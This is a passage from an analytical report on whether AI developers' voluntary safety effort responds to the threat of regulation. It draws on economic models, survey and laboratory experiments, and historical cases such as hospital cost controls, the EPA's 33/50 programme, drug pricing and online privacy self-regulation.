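In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, voluntary effort also makes a law less likely, because it gives the regulator less reason to push for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 40 to the regulator if the firm had done nothing, and that getting it passed with probability p costs the regulator 50p². The regulator's best choice is then p = 0.4. If the firm has already provided half of that benefit, the law would add only 20, and the best choice falls to p = 0.2. Someone who compared this firm with one that had done nothing would see more effort where the threat was lower, and might wrongly conclude that the threat did not matter.

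The January 2025 fall in the threat of regulation mostly avoids this problem, because an election, not a burst of safety work, caused it. Later events may not avoid it. For example, if Congress fails to legislate in 2027, that could be partly because the voluntary accord of September 2026 persuaded some members that a law would add little.

Fleckinger and Glachant also find that a firm may hold back its effort until negotiations begin. It acts early only if it expects the regulator to bargain hard, since early action then lowers what the regulator can demand. If it expects to get its way, it does better to save its concessions for the talks. When the regulator can only seek a law, the firm always does something early. So a developer that expected an easy negotiation with the White House might have volunteered little beforehand, even if it took the chance of a law seriously.

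### Pressure without a regulator

Customers and activists can punish a firm even when government does not. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models activists who can boycott a firm, a firm that can regulate itself, and a regulator who may or may not be active. Without an active regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott, and the possibility of boycotts helps the activists and hurts the firm. With an active regulator, the firm regulates itself to head off a public rule. Boycotts and self-regulation then help the firm and hurt the activists, who might have gained more from the rule.

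The 2015 version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* describes activism as a complement to self-regulation and a substitute for public regulation. If that holds for AI, the federal retreat of 2025 could have shifted the pressure on developers from officials to customers and campaigners. Total effort might then have changed little, but its content probably would have, because a boycott depends on issues that customers notice and care about. Customers are much more likely to respond to harm to a child using a chatbot than to tests for whether a model could help build a weapon, though those tests concern the kind of disaster SB 1047 was written to prevent.

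### Models written for AI

The pollution models leave out the race between developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this race as two teams working towards a large prize. A careful team pays for safety at every step and moves at speed 1. A careless team pays nothing for safety and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. Over time, teams copy whichever approach earns more.

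Two careless teams reach the prize faster than two careful ones, and a careless team racing a careful one wins the whole prize. This gives three outcomes when s is 1.5.

| Risk of disaster from carelessness | What pays the teams best as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

Safety effort can change here without any change in the law. If the risk rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the teams switch from careless to careful. If the risk then stays at 80 per cent but the speed advantage doubles to 3, they switch back, because teams are now careful only when the risk is above 89 per cent.

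Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other, before they start, to be careful. Either the other team or an outside institution slows down a team that breaks its promise, while a team that declined to promise faces no penalty. These pledges greatly reduce carelessness in the middle zone and leave teams free to take risks in the low-risk zone, where a blanket penalty would hold them back. Pledges work less well when punishing a team also slows the punisher a lot. If it slows both equally, some teams sign and cut corners anyway.

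In this model, a disaster harms only the team that caused it, which weakens the case for leaving low-risk teams alone. If the model also counted harm to everyone else, care would be the better choice over a wider range. The result on cheating is more relevant to the threat of regulation. Developers' 2023 pledges carried no penalty like the one in the model, so the result gives reason to expect some cheating even while the threat was high.

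*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a different relationship, between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. The developer invests in safety first, the specialist adds more, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the final product. With equal shares and every cost and revenue term set to 1, the paper's formulas give the following results.

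| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 in the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the developer stops investing because the law now forces the specialist to make up the difference. The product is slightly less safe than it was with no law. In the third row, both firms earn more than they did without a law, 0.25 each instead of about 0.19. Each gains from the other's investment, but without a law neither can trust the other to make it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation.

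In interpreting the record since 2023, it matters whom a threatened rule would bind. A bill aimed only at hospitals or banks that use AI would count as a rise in the threat of regulation on most measures, but it could lead a frontier developer to put less effort into safety. The result assumes that customers pay for safety, which is more plausible for a lower error rate in a medical product than for protection against a rare catastrophe.

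Neither AI model includes a developer that volunteers effort to head off a law. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, calls the work on AI development and regulation an emerging field and leaves open how public scandals change developers' incentives. Predictions about the federal retreat therefore have to combine the pollution models with the AI models' results on races.

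### Predictions that the evidence can test

If developers volunteer safety effort mainly to head off a law, four things should follow:

- **Revocable and hidden effort falls first.** A developer can drop a promise that only a future law would have enforced, and can cut work that nobody outside would miss.
- **Effort that another jurisdiction requires holds.** A change of president in Washington does not alter the penalty for breaking a European or Californian rule.
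- **Effort that pays for itself holds.** Developers should keep testing for faults that would drive customers away.
- **Effort returns when the threat returns,** as long as developers think it can still influence what government does.

The claim about hidden effort is the least certain. A firm that cared only about impressing legislators would have done little hidden work, so any it did may have had another purpose and may continue.

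Other explanations predict some of the same changes. Competition may have made the delays from safety work more damaging to developers. Models may have become dangerous enough that developers became more careful for their own sake. Or the government may have become hostile to safety conditions, so developers that insisted on them risked losing federal business or goodwill.

| Explanation | Effort from 2025 to mid-2026 | Effort from mid-2026 | Where the change should be largest |
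|---|---|---|---|
| Heading off a law | Falls | Recovers | Revocable promises and hidden work |
| Stronger competition | Falls as the race tightens | Keeps falling unless the race eases | Work that delays a release |
| Rising capability | Rises | Keeps rising | Tests and safeguards for the newly dangerous abilities |
| Hostile government | Falls | Recovers only if officials start asking for safeguards | Public conditions on use, especially at firms that want federal contracts |

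A fall in effort in 2025 would fit every explanation except rising capability, so when and where effort fell matters more than the fall itself. Competition should affect developers whether or not American law could reach them, and its effects should have no particular connection with January 2025. A hostile government should lead developers to hide their safety work, whereas a weaker threat of regulation gives them a reason to cut the hidden work. Flat effort would be harder to interpret, because more dangerous models could have raised effort by as much as the weaker threat reduced it. Comparing types of effort within the same company would help, for instance by checking whether it kept expanding its tests for cyberattacks while dropping promises unrelated to any new ability.

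## Experiments on voluntary programmes and the threat of regulation

Voluntary effort can head off a law only if it makes voters, activists or officials less eager for one. The threat of a law must also be enough to make firms volunteer. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately. They test the first with survey experiments, in which they describe a voluntary programme to people and ask whether they still want a law. They test the second with laboratory experiments, in which participants play polluters who will all be taxed if the group misses its target.

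### Whether voluntary programmes reduce the demand for a law

For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz surveyed about 7,300 people from three groups that press for environmental laws. The voters were 1,708 American adults. The activists were 2,374 people with ties to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. The officials, 923 in a first survey and 608 in a second, ranged from mayors and council members to legislative staff.

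Each participant first said whether the government should impose a strict law, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then read that companies had agreed to a voluntary programme and answered again. The programme covered either all the companies in the industry or half of them, and was either modest or ambitious. In a third question, the researchers kept the programme the same but switched the share of companies taking part. They used six issues and randomly assigned three to each activist and two to each voter.

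| Issue | Strict law | Modest programme | Ambitious programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonicotinoid insecticides | Ban | Free training for farmers in safe use | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
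| Plastic food packaging | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer |

Some of the modest programmes added little to what companies already had to do. Insecticide labels, for example, already had to explain how to avoid harming bees, so Malhotra and colleagues considered free training only a slight improvement.

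They measured support for the law on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much activists' support changed on the first issue they saw.

| Programme | Audubon group | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, ambitious | −20 | −19 |
| All companies, modest | −16 | −13 |
| Half the companies, ambitious | −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, modest | −3 | 0 |

A modest programme that every company joined therefore had most of the effect of an ambitious one on support for strict laws, while a programme that only half of them joined had almost no effect. Voters and officials also became less keen on strict laws after reading about modest programmes, and across the three groups the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part.

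In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) reports that supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of the team's simulations when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry adopted a modest programme and 4 per cent when it adopted an ambitious one. These figures depend on how the simulations turn opinions into political victories, so the changes in support are firmer evidence. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

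This complicates the claim that the public gains when firms head off a law. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, people stay out of politics only when the remaining gains don't justify the cost of a campaign. If people mostly notice how many firms have joined a voluntary programme, they may stay out even when a campaign would still have been worthwhile.

However, the design may exaggerate how little people care about depth. On any one issue, each participant saw either the modest programme or the ambitious one, and few people know whether 30 per cent recycled content is a lot. The same participant saw both levels of participation, so that difference was easy to notice. Among Audubon participants, an ambitious programme at half the companies cut support by 6 points when they read about it first, but had no such effect when they had already read about the whole industry joining. The gap between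 full and half participation remains when the analysis covers only the first programme each person saw, with ambitious programmes lowering the Audubon group's support by 19 points when all companies took part and by 8 points when half did.

Malhotra and colleagues tested participation only at 50 and 100 per cent. They wrote in a 2017 working paper that the effect appeared "only when nearly all companies" joined, but they did not test an industry with one or two holdouts. That is the relevant case for frontier AI, because with five to ten developers in the United States, one refusal leaves participation at 80 to 90 per cent. The experiment does not show whether the public would respond to that level more as it does to full participation or to half.

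If it is closer to half, free-riding becomes a bigger problem than in Dawson and Segerson's example, where one firm could satisfy the government by doing all the work. An AI developer with excellent safety practices would gain little political protection from them if its rivals did nothing. Developers would do better to agree on a short list of commitments that they could all accept. The White House commitments of 2023 resemble such a list, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 16 companies that signed them.

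If, as these results suggest, ambitious work earns little extra goodwill from the public, a wish to calm voters can explain why developers signed pledges but not why they ran expensive tests. A weaker threat of regulation in 2025 would then have done little to reduce their reasons for running those tests. Officials who can examine the work may be harder to satisfy than voters, as the Commerce Department was with Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026.

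### How far opinions carry into politics

Expressing support on a survey scale is different from voting or campaigning. Two features of the 2018 study also favour the companies. Participants were told to suppose that companies had taken the steps, so they had no reason to worry about broken promises. They also heard no opponent call the programme a sham, though they probably would in a real dispute.

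The surveys of officials are also limited by who responded. Only 9 per cent of those invited completed the first survey, and 6 per cent completed the second. About three quarters or more of the respondents worked in local government. Federal officials made up 11 per cent of the first sample and 6 per cent of the second, or roughly 140 people in total, and many federal decisions about AI are made by a handful of people.

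Druckman and Valdes ran an experiment that comes closer to political behaviour, testing how state legislators respond when a constituent's message mentions private politics, meaning attempts to change companies directly instead of through the law. Mentioning it made legislators of both parties engage less with the constituent and made Republicans less likely to take policy action. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators lose interest because they would get less credit for the change. This gives firms another way to prevent a law, since a legislator might drop an issue without believing that companies had solved it.

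The effect also appears outside American environmental policy. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a Swiss survey experiment on companies' social and environmental conduct outside their home country.

### When company action increases support for a law

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of whether people became more or less willing to make practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs compulsory once companies had adopted them. A company's announcement that it had adopted a practice might persuade people that companies were already dealing with the problem, or it might alert them to a problem that needed a law. Dana and Nadler found that announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

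Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different types of law the studies asked about. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, which weakens the case against requiring it of everyone. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went far beyond the voluntary programme. A fishing company that stays out of a fifth of the tuna's waters has offered a milder alternative to a ban on selling tuna, but it hasn't shown that it could survive such a ban.

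People's prior knowledge may also matter. Malhotra and colleagues described each problem, with arguments for and against the law, before they mentioned any company, so the programme could no longer draw anyone's attention to dying bees. An announcement that introduces people to a problem has more room to increase support. No study has directly tested either explanation, which would require varying the strictness of the law and people's prior knowledge in the same experiment.

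Officials can also read voluntary effort as a sign that a firm could do more. Dana and Nadler cite work by Lyon and Maxwell in which regulators demand higher compliance from firms that have advertised their green credentials.

If the type of law is what matters, a developer's safety framework could make one law more likely and another less likely. Publishing a framework shows that publication is feasible, so it may build support for a bill that would make publication compulsory, such as Obernolte and Trahan's. The same framework could reduce support for requiring a licence to release a model, which would burden developers far more.

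### How groups respond to a threat in the laboratory

The experiments on the other half of the theory come from research on farm runoff. A regulator can measure the pollution in a river but cannot afford to trace it to each farm. Segerson and Wu (2006) therefore proposed giving the farms a shared target to meet voluntarily, and taxing every farm based on the river's total pollution only if they miss it.

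An example with invented numbers shows how the threat works. Four farms each release 10 units of pollution into a river, and the regulator wants to reduce the total from 40 to 24. Cutting x units costs a farm x² dollars a year. If the farms miss the target, each must pay a yearly tax for three years, at $8 for every unit in the river above 22. Under the tax, each farm would cut 4 units, because any further cut would cost more than the $8 it saved. The river would then carry 24 units, 2 above the tax threshold, so each farm would pay $16 a year in tax, or $48 over the three years. Cutting 4 units voluntarily in the first year costs $16 and avoids the $48.

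That calculation assumes that the other three farms each cut 4 units. If one of them cuts nothing, another would have to cut 8 units to meet the target, which would cost it $64, so it would rather face the tax. And if a farm expects all the others to cut nothing, it can't meet the target even by eliminating its own pollution. Everyone cutting 4 units and nobody cutting any are therefore both stable outcomes.

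Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006) tested this arrangement in the laboratory in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*. The second outcome was a concern because earlier experiments had found that taxes on total pollution worked significantly worse when doing nothing was also a stable outcome. They therefore designed a second threat, a tax that becomes harsher the further the group falls short, so that a farm has a reason to cut some pollution even if it expects the others to fail. They compared both threats with a plain tax, and let some groups discuss their plans but not make binding agreements.

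*Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports that the severity of the threatened tax and whether participants could communicate were both critical to the outcome. The first result supports the theory's basic claim that people respond to the size of a threat. The second fits the coordination problem, because a farm that hears its neighbours promise to cut pollution has more reason to expect its own cuts to make a difference. Public pledges could give AI developers similar reason to expect their own safety efforts to matter, even without a penalty for breaking the pledges.

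The threat in these experiments is much clearer than any that AI developers faced in 2023 or 2024. Participants know the target, and they know that missing it will bring the tax. If the tax in the example instead followed a missed target only with probability p, and farms that escaped it could also do nothing for the next three years, the incentive to cooperate would be weaker. Cutting 4 units every year would cost a farm $64 over the four years. Doing nothing at first would cost it an average of 96p dollars, including the tax and the cuts it would make under the tax. A farm that trusted the others to cooperate would do so itself only if p were at least two thirds. With a tax threshold of 20 instead of 22, a probability of 44 per cent would be enough. No official told AI developers how much safety effort would spare them a law, so they had to guess the target as well as the probability of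 a law if they missed it.

Real companies, unlike these participants, can also lobby against the tax or try to get the target relaxed. They can withhold bad results too, whereas in the laboratory the regulator always knows how much pollution is in the river. The experiments therefore show that a threat can produce voluntary effort when effort is the main way to avoid the tax, but not how much a company would spend on safety when it could spend the money on lobbying instead. The survey experiments show that a broad voluntary programme could be politically useful, but they don't observe companies, so they can't show whether any firm started one for that reason.

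### The missing experiment on AI

No experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' pledges change support for AI regulation. The nearest evidence comes from studies of what people want from such regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries on what features people prefer in AI rules. On average, participants preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

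A general preference for government doesn't mean that pledges would fail. Many participants in the environmental experiments also began by supporting a strict law, then changed their minds when they read that a whole industry had acted. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people with high trust in AI itself may be less willing to see government intervene. These correlations cannot show what a pledge would do, but they suggest that it would have to persuade people that AI had become safer, and that improving a company's image might not be enough.

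Researchers could easily adapt the 2018 design. They could ask people whether developers should need a licence to release a powerful model, then tell them that all, all but one, or half of the leading developers had promised to test for dangerous capabilities. Some participants could also learn that a developer had later weakened its promise, a possibility the environmental experiments left out.

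## Industries in which the threat of regulation rose and fell

How companies behaved when a law became likely and then unlikely is a better test of the theory than any laboratory experiment. The most useful cases are those in which the threat visibly changed but government never imposed the rule, because once a rule is in force it is hard to tell voluntary restraint from compliance. Hospital costs in the 1970s, drug prices in the 1990s and online privacy around 2000 all fit. Toxic emissions around 1990 also fit, although the threat differed more from state to state than from year to year. But choosing cases this way favours industries that were good at defeating laws, and some of them may have succeeded through lobbying rather than restraint.

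### Hospital costs, 1977 to 1981

American hospitals' spending grew by an average of 15 per cent a year between 1968 and 1978. In April 1977, President Carter proposed limiting the growth of their revenue to about 9 per cent a year (Miller Center, *Jimmy Carter and the hospital industry*). The industry responded that December with a programme called the Voluntary Effort. It aimed to slow spending growth from 15.6 per cent in 1977 to 13.6 per cent in 1978 and 11.6 per cent in 1979, according to *Controlling Rising Hospital Costs*, Ginsburg and Wilson's (1979) report for the Congressional Budget Office. State committees of hospital associations and medical societies ran it. Some only circulated information, while others reviewed hospitals' budgets.

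In July 1978, the House Commerce Committee defeated Carter's bill, by a single vote according to Time's *Health Cost*. Carter tried again in March 1979 with a milder bill that would have imposed controls only if hospitals missed a spending guideline. All hospitals would be exempt if together they met the national guideline. Otherwise, a hospital would still be exempt if its state met the state's guideline or if the hospital met its own. This resembles the shared target that Segerson and Wu later proposed for farm runoff, but with some protection against free-riding, since a hospital that met its own guideline could avoid controls even if its neighbours overspent.

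On November 15, 1979, the House voted 234 to 166 for a substitute from Representative Richard Gephardt (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 593*). The substitute replaced the mandatory controls in Carter's bill with a national commission that would report on how well the hospitals' voluntary efforts were working. The Senate did not vote on Carter's bill after that, and *Hospital Cost Containment*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Lundy, 1982), treats the House vote as the end of his campaign for mandatory controls.

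| Year | Status of federal controls | Growth in hospital spending | Growth in prices hospitals paid | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | None proposed | 17.5% | 11.0% | 6.5 |
| 1976 | None proposed | 19.1% | 7.4% | 11.7 |
| 1977 | Carter proposes them in April | 15.6% | 7.6% | 8.0 |
| 1978 | House committee defeats them in July | 12.8% | 8.0% | 4.8 |
| 1979 | New bill in March; House rejects it in November | 13.4% | 11.1% | 2.3 |
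| 1980 | None in prospect | 17.0% | 11.6% | 5.4 |
| 1981 | None in prospect | 18.7% | About 14% | About 5 |

Ginsburg and Wilson give the figures up to 1978, and Lundy gives spending growth for 1980 and 1981. The 13.4 per cent for 1979 comes from FEE's *Government, Heal Thyself* (1980), a free-market article that defended the voluntary programme. The price figures for 1979 and 1980 are official forecasts, and the one for 1981 is Lundy's estimate of how much of that year's growth was due to higher prices.

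Hospital spending growth fell after Carter threatened controls and rose again after the House rejected them. Two months before the vote, Ginsburg and Wilson wrote that hospitals would probably make less effort to limit spending if the bill failed, because they were limiting it partly to show that controls were unnecessary. This is stronger evidence than the same explanation would be if it had been offered after the vote.

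The programme itself probably had a modest effect. Ginsburg and Wilson estimated with statistical models that, without it, spending would have grown by 13.9 per cent in 1978 instead of the actual 12.8 per cent. By that estimate, the programme accounts for 1.1 points of that year's 2.8-point slowdown, or about two fifths, and saved roughly $600 million. They put the chance that it had no effect at between one in six and one in three. They were unsure partly because the organisers had appealed to every hospital in the country, which left no comparison group.

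Hospitals also had a private reason to restrain costs. Carter's first bill measured growth from 1976, so a hospital that let its costs rise while Congress was debating risked exceeding the ceiling later. That incentive would have applied even to hospitals with no interest in preventing the law, so Ginsburg and Wilson had to estimate it separately. The monthly figures also fit poorly with the theory that the threat of regulation slowed cost growth. Growth was already slowing in 1977, before the Voluntary Effort began. It sped up in early 1978, while the bill was still pending, and slowed after the committee had defeated it. Delays may explain some of this, since hospitals cannot immediately change wage contracts or cancel equipment orders.

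Inflation is the main confounder. The last column of the table roughly corrects for it by subtracting the rise in the prices hospitals paid. On that measure, about half of the acceleration between 1979 and 1981 remains. But the 1979 figure may be low partly because hospital spending takes a while to catch up when prices jump. The same thing happened in 1974, when the difference dropped to 1.6 points in a year of very high inflation and then recovered to 6.5, although the end of federal wage and price controls that April may also have contributed. Hospitals probably did relax after November 1979, but it is unclear by how much.

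The Voluntary Effort announced goals every year until at least 1982, by which time hospital spending was growing faster than before the programme began. AI developers could likewise keep publishing safety frameworks while putting less effort into safety. Outsiders could see the hospitals' lapse because the industry's own surveys measured spending every month, but no comparable figure exists for AI safety.

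The hospitals' lobbying may also have mattered more than their restraint. Anne Wexler, a Carter aide quoted by the Miller Center, blamed the defeat on hospital boards, which included bank presidents and religious leaders in every representative's district. She added that patients never felt the rising costs because insurers paid the bills. AI developers have no similar network of local leaders, but the risk of a rare catastrophe may seem as remote to the public as hospital costs did to patients.

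### Toxic emissions and the 33/50 programme

Maxwell and colleagues used data on factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals to test their model of firms and campaigning citizens. Releases fell by 40 per cent between 1988 and 1992, and they fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups and in states with higher initial emissions. Both results fit the model, because a large membership makes campaigning easier and the public has more to gain from a law where pollution is heavy. Both also have other explanations, since heavy polluters may have had more cheap cuts left to make and states with many environmentalists may have had stricter officials.

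In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started 33/50, a voluntary programme that targeted the same 17 chemicals. Its name comes from its goals of cutting releases from their 1988 level by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The agency invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Each had to file a plan for reducing its emissions but faced no penalty for failing to carry it out.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied why firms joined the program and what happened afterward, using data on more than 300 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. Firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with more Sierra Club members per person, which suggests that some wanted to head off new rules. A recent enforcement action also raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points, in a sample where roughly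 half of the firms joined.

Joining seems to have reduced a firm's chance of inspection. The share of participants' factories inspected in a given year fell from 32 to 30 per cent after the programme began, while the share for other firms' factories rose from 25 to 28 per cent. The EPA had said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam conclude that participants did get relief, and that firms had joined partly because they expected it.

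It is less certain whether the programme reduced pollution. In the sample, participants cut their releases by 50 per cent between 1991 and 1995, while the other firms cut theirs by 34 per cent. But the firms that joined might have cleaned up anyway, and industry was getting cleaner in general. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, though these made up less than 15 per cent of releases. Innes and Sam still found an effect after adjusting for the kinds of firms that joined and for changes over time. But they cite a 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna in which the effect disappeared once the general trend was accounted for, so the question remains in dispute.

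The comparison between states has no good equivalent in AI. A factory pollutes the state it stands in, but an AI developer usually trains one model and sells it across the country, so its safety effort cannot vary much with local politics. The finding on inspections is more useful because it suggests that firms may volunteer to win lenient treatment under officials' existing powers, even when no new law is expected. AI developers have had a similar reason to stay on good terms with officials since the Commerce letter of June 2026. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 is at least as consistent with this motive as with a wish to prevent a statute.

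### Drug prices in 1993 and 1994

Merck promised in 1990 not to raise its drug prices faster than inflation, but no other major drug company followed until President Clinton took office in January 1993 and set up a task force on health care reform. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, report that nine companies, including Merck, had made the promise by March and that another twelve made it during the rest of the year. Share prices also reflected the threat, with drug companies losing, by one measure, over 40 per cent of their value relative to the market while the task force was preparing its plan. The steepest fall followed leaks that the task force favoured price controls.

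The companies recognized the free-riding problem. In March 1993, their trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could enforce the promises, with independent audits and a policy for members that broke them. The department refused on October 1.

The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram examined the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes were within 0.05 percentage points of 4.2 per cent. Before then, only one or two changes in any half-year had been that size. The figure was odd because the companies had promised to raise prices no faster than inflation, and consumer prices had not risen that fast since 1991. The only match Ellison and Wolfram could find was the previous year's rise in drug manufacturers' prices.

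Companies that sold more of their drugs to the elderly were more exposed, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, gave government an easy way to control what it paid. These companies were more likely to choose 4.2 per cent in 1993, though that result is statistically weak, and in 1992 they had been more likely to go above a similar range. The other measure of exposure, how long a company's patents had left to run, made no clear difference to whether it chose 4.2 per cent. *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, an earlier paper by the same economists, found that companies with longer patents slowed their price rises more than competitors in 1992 and 1994, but found no clear difference between companies in 1993. There is therefore better evidence that the industry responded than there is about which companies responded most.

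List prices are public, but most large buyers negotiate discounts. Ellison and Wolfram also looked at the prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics and found some bunching, but it was much less clear than in list prices. They suggest that the companies may have cared mainly about appearances, or may have tried to hold down actual prices but found it too complicated with so many products and buyers.

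Two older studies that they cite also suggest that firms respond on issues that have the public's attention. During the oil shocks of the late 1970s, large American oil companies were more likely to lower the price of home heating oil, relative to the price of oil they sold to power companies, when television news covered the subject heavily. Later, large credit card issuers were more likely to cut interest rates after legislators threatened to cap them. When an issuer announced a cut, its share price rose and so did those of its competitors, which is consistent with competitors free-riding on the cut.

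If AI developers behave like the drug companies, the threat of regulation should affect their published frameworks and system cards much more than the testing that outsiders don't see. But the drug companies had to agree only on a number, which anyone could check against a price list, while AI developers would have to agree on something much vaguer, such as how thoroughly to test a model. An agreement to delay releases could also raise the same antitrust problem.

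The aftermath is the part of this case that fits the theory least well. Congress shelved Clinton's plan in September 1994, yet Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies then raised prices faster. The average price paid for antibiotics kept slipping until the data end in 1996. The main confounder is that health plans were learning to bargain for discounts, which could explain part of the slowdown in 1993 as well as the missing rebound. Hospitals may have behaved differently because insurers still paid most of their bills with little resistance, so nothing else held spending down when the political pressure eased. An AI developer whose large customers insist on safety testing would be in a position more like the drug companies'.

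### Online privacy programmes around 2000

Internet companies began setting up privacy programmes in the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took an interest in how they handled personal data. In *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, a July 1999 report to Congress, the commission set out plans to help industry fully implement its own protections. A year later it judged that these efforts had fallen well short and asked Congress for a law, which Congress did not pass. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history published by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, describes what became of five industry-run programmes.

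| Programme | Started | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | Closed in 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Little or no activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline Privacy Program | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | Shrank from 12 members to 2 by 2002; revived in 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Handed its work to other groups in 2002 |

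The Individual Reference Services Group was a group of companies that sold information used to identify or locate people. When it closed, it said a new financial privacy law had made its rules unnecessary. According to Gellman and Dixon, the law did not cover the group's members, who had lost interest in paying for the programme once they no longer feared regulation.

The Network Advertising Initiative is the best evidence of the five, because the threat of regulation fell and then returned. The group formed in 1999, while the FTC was examining how advertisers track people online. By 2002, the commission's interest had faded and the group had only two members left. Its rules required audits of members, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried them out. TRUSTe, the company that handled complaints, published less and less about them and stopped reporting on them separately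 in 2006. When the FTC took up the subject again in 2008, the group drafted new rules, asked for public comment for the first time and gained members.

The dot-com crash is the main confounder. Many internet companies failed or merged between 2000 and 2002, and the survivors had less money for trade groups, so membership would probably have fallen even if the FTC had kept up its pressure. The revival in 2008 is harder to explain by the crash, but by then online advertising was also a much bigger business with more companies to recruit. BBBOnline fits the pattern less well because it kept taking applications for about five years after the others had faded. Gellman and Dixon also wrote to warn against relying on self-regulation, and they count a programme's disappearance as a failure in itself. They show that the organisations declined, but don't show that companies treated personal data worse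 afterwards.

Of the four cases, this one looks most like AI. The firms were in a fast-moving technology business, outsiders could not see how they handled data, and they could easily drop their promises. The Network Advertising Initiative kept its published principles for years while the audits and reports that would have tested them lapsed. One difference from AI is that the privacy groups depended on dues from members who got little else in return. The large AI developers employ their own safety staff, whose work can also make a model more reliable for customers, so they have more reason to keep that work going.

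### When firms keep their commitments

Companies that join a self-regulation programme do not always change their behaviour. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when they do, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their promise.

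This is in tension with the 33/50 programme, which rewarded firms for joining by inspecting them less often. If close supervision makes firms keep their promises, fewer inspections make them less likely to do so. The threat of regulation may persuade firms to sign up but do little to make them perform unless somebody checks.

The facilities in this study were under a binding law throughout, and following through meant complying with it better. AI developers mostly promise things that no law requires, so the study cannot show how they respond to the chance of a future law. Its main confounder is that regulators choose which facilities to watch, possibly for reasons that also affect how those facilities behave.

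Even so, the result bears on the White House commitments of 2023, which developers made under threat of regulation and without regular inspection. On Short and Toffel's evidence, those were poor conditions for keeping them, even before the threat receded in 2025. The finding about past offenders is more worrying for AI than for air pollution. If the developers with the weakest safety records are also the least likely to keep their promises, voluntary commitments will have the least effect at the companies where an accident is most likely.

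## Independent scores of AI developers before and after 2025

Scorecards, in which outside researchers rate every developer against the same list of questions, are the closest thing AI safety has to the hospitals' monthly spending surveys. Two groups published scorecards both before and after January 2025, when the threat of regulation fell. If developers had mainly been trying to head off a law, their scores should have dropped. Scores rose in one series and fell in the other, but changes in method account for much of both the rise and the fall.

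### Promises kept by the end of 2024

A third group, researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored developers on evidence available by December 31, 2024, just before the federal retreat. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. These include whether outsiders had attacked a company's models to find flaws, and whether the company limited which staff could access its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself.

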